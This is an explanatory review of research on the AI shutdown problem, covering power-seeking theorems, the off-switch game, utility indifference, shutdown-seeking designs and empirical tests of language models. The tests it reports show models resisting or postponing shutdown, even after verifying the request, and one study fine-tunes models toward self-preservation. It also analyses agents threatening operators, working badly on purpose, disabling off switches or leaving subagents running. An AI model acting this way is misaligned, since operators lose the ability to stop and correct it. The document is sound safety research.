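Suppose a goal with reward D for the shutdown state and r for a recurrent state makes shutdown optimal. Because no reward is negative, heading for the recurrent state is worth at least rV, so D must be at least rV. If V is greater than 1, D must also be greater than r (ignoring the case where both are zero). When the two rewards are swapped, the recurrent state is worth at least DV and shutdown is worth only r, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

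The condition on γ ensures that V is greater than 1. If a robot first enters a room at step k and then stays there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). For a room one step away, V exceeds 1 at any positive γ. A room two steps away requires γ above 0.5, and a room ten steps away requires γ above about 0.82. At γ = 0.9, rooms up to 22 steps away meet the condition. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state eventually meets the condition.

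Let n be the number of recurrent states that meet the condition. Each goal that favors shutdown then has n swapped versions that oppose it, and no two shutdown-favoring goals share a swapped version. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore applies, and at least n times as many compatible goals oppose shutdown as favor it. If the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal, it avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

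### The case of four rooms

Let γ be 0.9, and let the robot have four rooms, each one step away. Staying in a room with reward r is worth 10r, while shutdown gives its reward D only once. The robot's goal assigns 50 to shutdown and 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms. The best room is worth 40, so the robot shuts down. If the 50 is swapped with any room's reward, that room is worth 500 and the robot goes there instead. Only one of these five goals leads to shutdown, so a robot given one of them at random avoids shutdown with probability 4/5. Counting all 120 ways of arranging the five rewards gives the same probability, because 24 put the 50 on shutdown and 96 put it in a room.

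But 80% is only a minimum. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, shutdown is never the best choice, since even when its reward is 5, the best room is worth 40. If the five rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is more than ten times the highest room reward, which happens one time in 50,000. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent collects the shutdown reward at every step, so shutdown would be best one time in five under the same distribution.

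Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore combines the difference in options with a large difference in value. Their proof also relies on shutdown being rewarded only once. If shutdown were rewarded at every step, its visit count would be 1/(1 − γ). A room two steps away has a count of γ/(1 − γ), which is lower at every γ below 1, so swapping the rewards could leave shutdown optimal.

### What the theorem assumes

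Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, which is drawn at random from the compatible set. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high. The agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Some of these are substantive. If rewards can be negative, a penalty on the way to a room could make shutdown the better choice even after the swap, as in the earlier corridor example. An agent also may not learn a goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

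The shutdown state must also be new to the agent. If developers regularly shut the agent down in training and reward it for accepting this, the training data constrains the value of shutdown, and many of the swaps would produce goals that don't fit that data.

The conclusion depends most heavily on the assumption that training leaves the rewards in unvisited states unconstrained, so that the agent is equally likely to learn any way of filling them in. (With infinitely many reward functions, "equally likely" also needs a definition, which Krakovna and Kramar don't settle on. Thorstad suggests bounding the rewards and rounding them off to get a finite set.)

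### An unattended snake

Thorstad objects to this assumption. Suppose you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake. You have never been in this situation, but you walk away because you have learned that stealing is wrong. You could also kill the snake or use it to scare children, but pointing out these extra options barely changes the chance that you walk away.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that a goal that favors walking away is no more likely than its swapped version, which favors stealing. The chance of walking away is then at most one half, and it falls with each further option. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems are nothing like this, because they learn to represent features such as snakes and theft and apply what they have learned to new cases. An agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests may likewise honor one in a state it has never visited.

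*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned language models on single question-and-answer examples to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. The models were then tested in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each up to eight turns long. Training on rewritten answers that argued for continued operation produced the strongest self-preservation in these longer exchanges. The scenarios were close in subject to the training examples, so this is only modest evidence that training shapes behavior in new shutdown situations, in this case toward self-preservation.

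Thorstad accepts the weaker concern that current training may include too few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks for the right lesson to generalize. That concern needs separate evidence because it depends on what training contains, and the theorem does not distinguish between kinds of training.

### If some goals are likelier than others

Part of the theorem survives without equal probabilities. Suppose that each swapped version of a goal is at least ρ times as likely as the shutdown-favoring goal it came from. The versions are all distinct, so the total probability of goals that oppose shutdown is at least nρ times that of the goals that favor it. The agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

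$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + n\rho}.$$

| Recurrent states (n) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1/4 | ρ = 1/36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 40 | 97.6% | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.7% |

Training that makes each swapped version 36 times less likely lowers the guaranteed minimum to 10% when there are four alternatives, but only slightly when there are 400, provided that ρ stays the same as the number of alternatives grows.

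The snake example suggests that it wouldn't. If training has a 95% chance of teaching an agent to honor shutdown requests, only 5% is left to divide among the goals that oppose shutdown. Adding another room gives each of those goals a smaller share without raising the total.

A preference for simple goals has a similar effect. Picking out one of n states to receive the shutdown reward takes about log₂ n extra bits of description. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, each swapped version is roughly 1/n as likely as the original, and all n together are about as likely as the original. The chance of avoiding shutdown is still substantial, but it no longer approaches certainty as n grows.

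The count is a reasonable guide for an agent whose training taught it nothing relevant to the new situation. For any other agent, the prediction also depends on how much training reduces the probability of goals that oppose shutdown, and the theorem has no term for that reduction.

### Small changes to a safe environment

In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, none of the states ahead of the agent appeared in its training. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment also does so in a slightly different one.

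They represent shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. The set can be a single off state, or it can include any irreversible handover of control to people. The modeler can add conditions, such as counting a state as safe only if the agent shut down without first creating other agents elsewhere.

Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. To compare environments, they use a *bisimulation metric*, which treats two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states:

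$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left\{ c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(s,a), P(s',a)\big) \right\}.$$

Here c_R and c_T are weights that add up to 1, and W_d is the least movement of probability needed to turn one set of transition probabilities into the other, where moves between more distant states count for more. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

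Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires the safe states to be isolated, meaning that no other state in the new environment closely resembles them.

Without isolation, an arbitrarily small change can make the result fail. One counterexample adds a state in which the agent "plays dead". The agent earns almost nothing there and nearly always stays, but one action gives it a small chance of leaving. If that chance and the reward for trying are both 0.001, with γ = 0.9, c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, and the state it would escape to is at distance 1 from shutdown, then the "plays dead" state is only about 0.01 away from real shutdown. An agent that keeps trying to leave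 stays there for 1000 steps on average.

In Gunter and colleagues' construction, every route that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy, however cooperative, could reach the real shutdown state. They describe the agent's behavior as deceptive, but the example better illustrates a faulty off switch than an agent choosing to deceive.

Their second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. The states are the model's internal representations of its inputs, and the actions are the tokens it can produce. If small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the output probabilities, then the chance of eventually reaching a safe state can't suddenly drop. For small enough changes, it falls by at most the size of the change multiplied by

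$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before shutting down. With one ordinary state, one safe state and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, λ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 110. If the chance is 1%, the multiplier is 10,100, and a change of size 0.0001 is already enough to make the bound useless.

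Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for realistic changes. They also note that a more capable model will better distinguish testing from deployment, which makes its representations of the two less similar. Both results concern only whether the agent eventually shuts down, so it could resist for a long time first. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step would count as safe with N equal to a million.

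Most practical cases fall between those the two papers cover. A newly deployed system faces situations that differ from training by more than these bounds allow, but it has still learned something relevant to them. Experiments are needed to determine how such a system responds to shutdown.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes. They asked thirteen language models to solve a list of math problems. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

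According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told models to comply with shutdown, the rate dropped to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown should come before "literally any other instruction".

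Google DeepMind's interpretability team then clarified the strongest instruction by explaining what a model had to do to shut down. Thorstad reports that this eliminated resistance in all three models the team tested. The models also did not resist when the instructions added that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, a situation in which one would expect a desire to survive to appear.

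These models date from 2025. The broadest evidence on newer ones comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which turns recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests. Each test cuts a recording off at some point, inserts a request to stop, and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that proves the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on all count as non-compliance.

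The study tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

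Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the two benchmarks without any way to verify requests. They also hid a fake shutdown request in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check (%) | Non-compliance without it (%) | Stopped on fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
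| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

All figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the second column, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't verify them, and none when it could. A test without verification therefore counts some reasonable caution about who is asking as resistance.

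Some non-compliance remained even after models verified the shutdown request. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed shutdown because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". Nearly a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses are less clear, because the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay but chose the action for postponing.

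### A shutdown value that changes with the wording

Shutdown in these tests means leaving a task unfinished. If being off had a fixed value, an agent at a given point in a given task would respond the same way however the operator phrased the request.

The SWE-chat results don't fit this. Biyani and colleagues inserted all six requests at the same points in the same conversations. The non-compliance rate was 2.7% for a plain instruction to stop, 2.4% for a request that cited a production emergency, and only 0.3% for a message that the task had been cancelled. For Qwen, the rate for the plain instruction was 18.2%.

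The wording of a request can change the value of continuing or the value of shutting down. The cancellation message adds that nobody will use the agent's changes, which removes the reason to finish and so lowers the value of continuing. An instruction that puts shutdown above everything else raises the value of complying. A modeler can account for both effects by including the request in the state, so that being off after a clear order has a different value from being off without one. The tests are therefore evidence against giving the off state a single constant value, but not against Markov decision processes in general.

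The timing of non-compliance provides another check, because the delivery robot described earlier had more reason to resist shutdown halfway through its route than at the start. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% at the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% at the end, and more of the later responses claimed that the task was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle but fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer of the late responses put the task first or claimed that it was nearly finished. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed roughly level. An unfinished task appears to be one of several influences on non-compliance.

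### Ambiguous instructions or a reason to stay on

The rival explanation is that the models were trying to follow instructions but couldn't tell which took priority. They had been told to finish a task and then learned they would be shut down before finishing it. DeepMind's result is the best evidence for this explanation, since a robust drive to survive should not disappear when the instructions are made clearer.

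ShutdownMod contains similar evidence. Without the signature check, non-compliance on both benchmarks was highest when the request was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop. Kimi K3 apparently took one such request as a deadline, and resolved to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Ambiguous instructions don't explain all of the resistance. Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67% of the time after an instruction that explicitly addressed the conflict, and some newer models kept working after verifying a plain order to stop ("do not continue with the task").

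The two explanations also overlap. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown only to complete its task, and a language model that resists shutdown to finish its math problems may be reasoning the same way about a goal from its prompt. If so, a clearer instruction works by changing the goal, much as LeCun proposed adding safeguard terms to the coffee robot's objective. That makes the behavior easier to correct, but a successful correction doesn't show that instrumental reasoning was absent.

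The tests don't provide good evidence that models value their own survival across tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. In one study it covers, researchers put sixteen models in crisis scenarios where a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal, so the models may simply have been solving the immediate problem. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly cautions that in a simpler test, where a model chooses between "keep" and "stop", a preference for "keep" does not demonstrate a motive or an intention to survive.

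The low rates in ShutdownMod are also limited as evidence. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed and recorded only the models' responses, so a decision to stop never led to a lasting shutdown. Two other language models used as judges easily recognized the benchmark tests as evaluations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The SWE-chat tests were harder to recognize. They scored 0.79 on average, on a scale where 1 means certainly a test, while genuine conversations from another collection scored 0.81.

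These results also don't directly test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Developers train language models extensively to follow instructions, so the models have already learned something about how to respond to an instruction to stop. The high compliance rates do show that a system can have many alternatives to shutdown and still nearly always accept it when asked. But Biyani and colleagues gave the models no opportunity to prevent a request, so an agent that would have talked its operator out of ever asking could still have had a perfect score.

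## Choosing the value of being shut down

A system that stops whenever someone asks may still have a reason to keep people from asking if its shutdown value is lower than its continuation value. Designers can choose the shutdown value, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper sets the utility of being off to 0.

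Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and shutdown is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits and the person knows whether the action is good, she allows a good action and switches the robot off to prevent a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch working and waiting for her decision.

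Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational person to decide, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the gain from waiting grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value moves away from zero.

The gain exists only because the person's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning tripped the switch 40% of the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average without changing its behavior, but only if it can't learn more about the reward, and here the robot can learn from the person's decision.

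Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off to 0 "without loss of generality". This is correct as long as the modeler measures the action's value from the same point. But it hides how much the result depends on where being off falls among the possible outcomes. If being off is worth d to both the person and the robot, the gain from waiting is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, d)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], d).$$

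| Value of being off (d) | Act at once | Wait for the person | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| −5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| −12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The gain is largest at d = 2, where acting and switching off are equally good and the person's knowledge matters most. In the first row, the robot's next best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 5. In the last row, even the bad action is better than having the robot off, as might be true of a machine that keeps a patient breathing. The person would then never press the switch, so the robot has no reason to keep or disable it.

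The formula also assumes that the person and the robot agree about d. Suppose being off is worth 0 to the person, but a designer's mistake leads the robot to value it at −12. She still blocks the bad action, so waiting is worth 6 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 to the robot, while acting is worth 2. The robot disables the switch even though it is as unsure about the action as before. Uncertainty about the task therefore keeps the robot from disabling the switch only if the robot is roughly right about the value of being off.

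### Mistaken people and misheard answers

A real person sometimes makes the wrong choice. If she is wrong with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e when d = 0. The robot then waits as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. At d = −5 this limit falls to 18%, so a lower shutdown value also makes the robot less tolerant of human error.

The limit also depends on the robot's confidence. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot goes ahead without asking if the human is wrong more than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain about the action ignores anyone who might make a mistake. People sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

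The calculations in *The Off-Switch Game* assume a person who rarely errs when the stakes are high and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics of its beliefs about the action and the person.

Designers could get a robot to always defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had another way to learn what she wants, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

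In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth (2025) gives two reasons why such a robot might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use sets of probabilities instead of one, sometimes prefer not to learn. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sophisticated agent should allow for the chance that it will update incorrectly.

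This objection is weak in the original game. When the person is rational and fully informed, waiting gives the better of U and 0 in every case. Any agent that prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better will therefore wait, whether or not it values information. The robot also doesn't have to update on the answer, because the person makes the final decision. Neth's objection matters more in realistic settings, where the robot has to interpret what people tell it and then choose again.

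The second reason is that the robot might misunderstand the person. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes nine times in ten, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

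So Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, and a little noise can cancel this gain. If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or "no" for "yes", one time in fifty, the expected value of asking falls to about 39.7, and Rob does better to book without asking. Asking is better only if the error rate is below about 1.2%. In Russell's original version, with values from −40 to 60, asking raises the expected value from 10 to 18, and Rob can tolerate an error rate of up to about 31%. A robot that knows more about someone's preferences will therefore stop consulting them at a lower level of noise.

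### Compensation for being switched off

Another option is to set the utility of being shut down equal to the utility the agent would expect if it kept running. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. The AI has a strong reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but would have no such reason if it were indifferent to the explosion.

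Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply this idea to a shutdown button. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, for its task and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. The button determines which applies, and a compensation term θ closes the gap between them:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody presses it,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = V_N - V_S.$$

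Here V_N is what the agent expects from U_N if nobody presses the button, and V_S is what it expects from U_S if somebody does. If the chance of a press is q, the agent's expected utility is

$$(1-q)V_N + q(V_S + V_N - V_S) = V_N.$$

Since q drops out, the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. For the working robot with r = 1 and γ = 0.9, V_N is 10. If shutdown without compensation is worth 0, the compensation is 10.

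The compensation has to change with the agent's prospects. If the robot finds a job worth 12 and θ stays at 10, it would give up almost 2 to avoid being shut down. If its job instead drops in value to 8, it would give up almost 2 to have someone press the button.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements. They wanted an agent that would neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button, but would also preserve the shutdown behavior when it modified itself or built new systems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise requires that the agent want to keep the switch in place, but indifference gives it no reason to do so.

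Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the robot's utility by 0.1. The robot expects a utility of 10 whether or not the button works, so it won't make the repair. It would even disable a working button if doing so saved electricity worth 0.01. For the same reason, a robot that builds helpers has no incentive to make them respond to the button. A helper that keeps working after the robot is off can defeat the purpose of the shutdown, so *Human Control* (2023) counts the robot as shut down only if any subagents have also stopped.

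The formula also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, because its expected utility is V_N for every value of q. Suppose a robot can choose between a job worth 10 that leaves a load hanging from a crane if someone shuts the robot down partway through, and a job worth 9 that is safe to stop at any time. The robot takes the first job even when a press is 90% likely, because θ compensates it for a bad shutdown as well as for lost work.

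The robot can also gain an incentive to get itself shut down if the designer calculates V_N as the average over the cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose a project has an even chance of being worth 20 or nothing, so that it is worth 10 on average. If the robot gets the operators to press whenever the project fails, all the remaining cases are successes, so V_N rises to 20, and the compensation brings the failures up to 20 too. The designer can avoid this by basing V_N on what would have happened without a press, but the robot then needs a good model of events that didn't occur.

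Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard indifference as the most this approach can achieve, whereas the robot in their off-switch game has a positive reason to protect the switch. That is a real advantage, but utility indifference has the advantage of not requiring the agent to care about people or to believe that they know better.

### An agent that wants to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and putting obstacles in its way. People remove the obstacles once the AI has done something useful. In this design the shutdown value is always higher than the continuation value, and the AI does the useful work because it has no quicker way to get shut down.

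If developers worry that the AI might learn to hack, for example, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in return for completed tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off. Goldstein and Robinson use shutdown as a tripwire, as Martin and colleagues proposed for agents with negative rewards, but they also want the agent to do useful work first.

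Proponents of giving an AI the goal of being shut down argue that this goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, since a designer could define shutdown as computing activity below some threshold. The goal is also hard to overdo. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and still use resources to reduce the small chance that it has miscounted. A shutdown-seeking AI can't do anything like that after it succeeds, because it is off. It could still take extreme steps beforehand if it judged that a first attempt might fail.

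The main objection to giving shutdown a high value, from Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that wants to be off has a reason to manipulate people into turning it off. It might threaten them or do its job badly on purpose, which would make it dangerous, useless or both.

Suppose shutdown is worth D when it happens and the assigned task takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, doing the task is worth 0.35D. A threat takes one step and gets the robot shut down half the time; when it fails, the robot does the task after all. The threat is then worth

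$$0.5 \times 0.9D + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.35D \approx 0.61D,$$

so the robot makes the threat.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows the environment needs a better design. They suggest a "slow shutdown," in which operators cut a misbehaving AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't manipulate anyone or speed up the process. A provocation that leads to shutdown only after twenty steps is worth 0.12D to the AI, which is less than the value of doing the task. When a design fails, the AI turns itself off or people turn it off, and the designers can try again.

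This reply works if people can carry out the slow shutdown. It is less convincing when the threat is serious enough that they have to cut the power immediately, because the AI then gets what it wants at once. The delay also deters only an agent that discounts the future. If γ is 1, shutdown after twenty steps is worth as much as shutdown now, so the robot picks the most reliable route to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson don't claim to have shown that a suitable environment always exists. They say that a decisive objection would have to show that designing one is impossible, which seems too lenient a standard for a safety measure.

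They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to check that the training process is safe, and then giving the deployed system a different goal. This avoids manipulation of users but removes the tripwire after deployment.

How an AI with the goal of being shut down behaves depends heavily on what it counts as shutdown. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, it may set up defenses beforehand so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. If training teaches it to value pressing the shutdown button, it may disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. If it regards its copies as parts of itself, it may try to destroy them all and anything in the way. Even an AI with the intended goal might resist attempts to replace that goal, since the change would make shutdown less likely.

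### A request to stop as evidence

The value of being off can also depend on what the agent has just learned. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat the unpleasant thing in its mouth than drop it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, an AI may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to.

Thorstad gives two reasons for such a change. One is that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Suppose the AI's work is worth 10 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1000 instead. Continuing has an expected value of about 9, while being off is worth 0. Operators ask for a shutdown 90% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 1% of the time otherwise. After a request, the probability of a catastrophe rises to

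$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\%,$$

and continuing is worth about −73. The agent now wants to be off, although nobody has changed its utility function.

For this to work, the agent has to care about the harm that prompted the request. A coffee robot that values only coffee could reach the same 8.3% and carry on, because it would care about a catastrophe only if the catastrophe affected the coffee. The agent also has to believe that people have good reasons for their requests. If it thought that operators made requests equally often whether or not a catastrophe was coming, it would learn nothing from the request.

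If the harm is large, however, the agent doesn't need to care much about it to shut down. In the example, it shuts down if it gives the catastrophe more than about a ninth of its full weight. If the harm were only −20, even an agent that gave it full weight would keep going, since continuing would still be worth about 7.5. The evidence argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes, which are Thorstad's concern, and weaker for everyday requests to stop.

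The other reason is that the agent may value respecting people's wishes for its own sake. Such an agent can obey a shutdown request and still prefer not to receive one. Suppose work is worth 10, being off is worth 0, and ignoring a request subtracts 15. Once someone has asked, continuing is worth −5, so the agent shuts down. But it would give up almost 10 to prevent a request it knew was coming.

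A toy model in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows the same pattern. A "child" agent earns its own rewards, plus a reward for serving requests from a "mother" who supervises it. The child can switch the mother off. In the training environment, it keeps her on only if the reward for serving a request is at least 0.82 times its own reward. Below that ratio, it switches her off instead of defying her. When the child's own reward was high, agents whose mother could stop them frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version, while those whose mother corrected them almost never did. A fixed reward for obedience has the same weakness as a fixed θ, because the value needed rises with what the agent could earn by staying on.

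An agent that cares about the harm itself has the opposite incentive. It wants well-informed people to be able to stop it, for the same reason that the robot in the off-switch game does. This makes concern for outcomes a better basis for shutdown than obedience alone, but it also requires more from the designers. People want an off switch partly in case they fail to give an AI the right values, and here the switch works only if they have at least partly succeeded. Thorstad answers that an AI can fall well short of doing everything people want and still stop when they emphatically warn it of a catastrophe. The one-ninth figure supports him, provided that the AI actually cares about people and didn't merely appear to in training.

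### Why any preference creates a motive

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what all agents with a preference about being shut down have in common. His First Theorem applies in a "shutdown-influencing state", where an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

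Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other prospects are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it will do next and valuing its present actions accordingly.
- It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects that it finds equally good.
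- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 9. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected values of these three actions are 9.5, 9.9 and 9.1, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If being off were worth 11, the expected values would be 10.5, 10.1 and 10.9, and the agent would try to cause one.

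In general, preventing a press adds

$$(g - f)(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}),$$

where g is the chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone and f is the lower chance if it interferes. This is positive whenever staying on is worth more than being off, however small the difference. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical values. Thinking ahead turns each action into a gamble between the two results, and the last assumption makes the agent choose the gamble with the best chance of the result it prefers. The third and fourth assumptions ensure that the act of interfering doesn't count against it.

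His Second Theorem explains why it is hard to avoid having a preference. Consider an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Suppose it can also compare any two prospects, so that it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. A short life with 3 facts can then be exactly as good as at most one of the long lives, because the long lives all differ in value. Of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most 6 and must have a preference in at least 30. A single well-chosen shutdown value therefore can't remove the motive across all the situations that a useful agent will face. (Thornley's own proposal gives up the assumption that the agent can compare any two prospects.)

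Utility indifference keeps the robot from preferring to be on or off by adjusting the value of shutdown in every situation. As Thornley points out, this violates his first assumption, because adding a third option can change the robot's preference between being off and doing a particular job. If the robot's only job is worth 10, the adjustment makes being off worth 10 too, and the robot is indifferent between them. If a job worth 12 becomes available, being off is also worth 12, and the robot now prefers being off to doing the old job.

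A shutdown-seeking AI meets the conditions for the second half of the theorem, and Goldstein and Robinson accept the result. They expect the AI to try to cause its own shutdown, and they rely on the environment to make useful work the easiest way to get shut down.

The off-switch game isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the robot's choice there affects more than the probability of being shut down. If the robot waits and nobody switches it off, the action is certainly good and worth 10. If it disables the switch, it also stays on, but the action is worth only 2 on average. By waiting, the robot accepts a lower chance of acting so that it acts only when the action is good.

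Thorstad makes the related criticism that Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request a shutdown. After a request, an agent that cares about the consequences may prefer to be off, and the theorem then implies that it will help cause the shutdown. Thornley counts this as a failure because he wants an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of the shutdown button, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an AI that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

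### An agent that dislikes tampering

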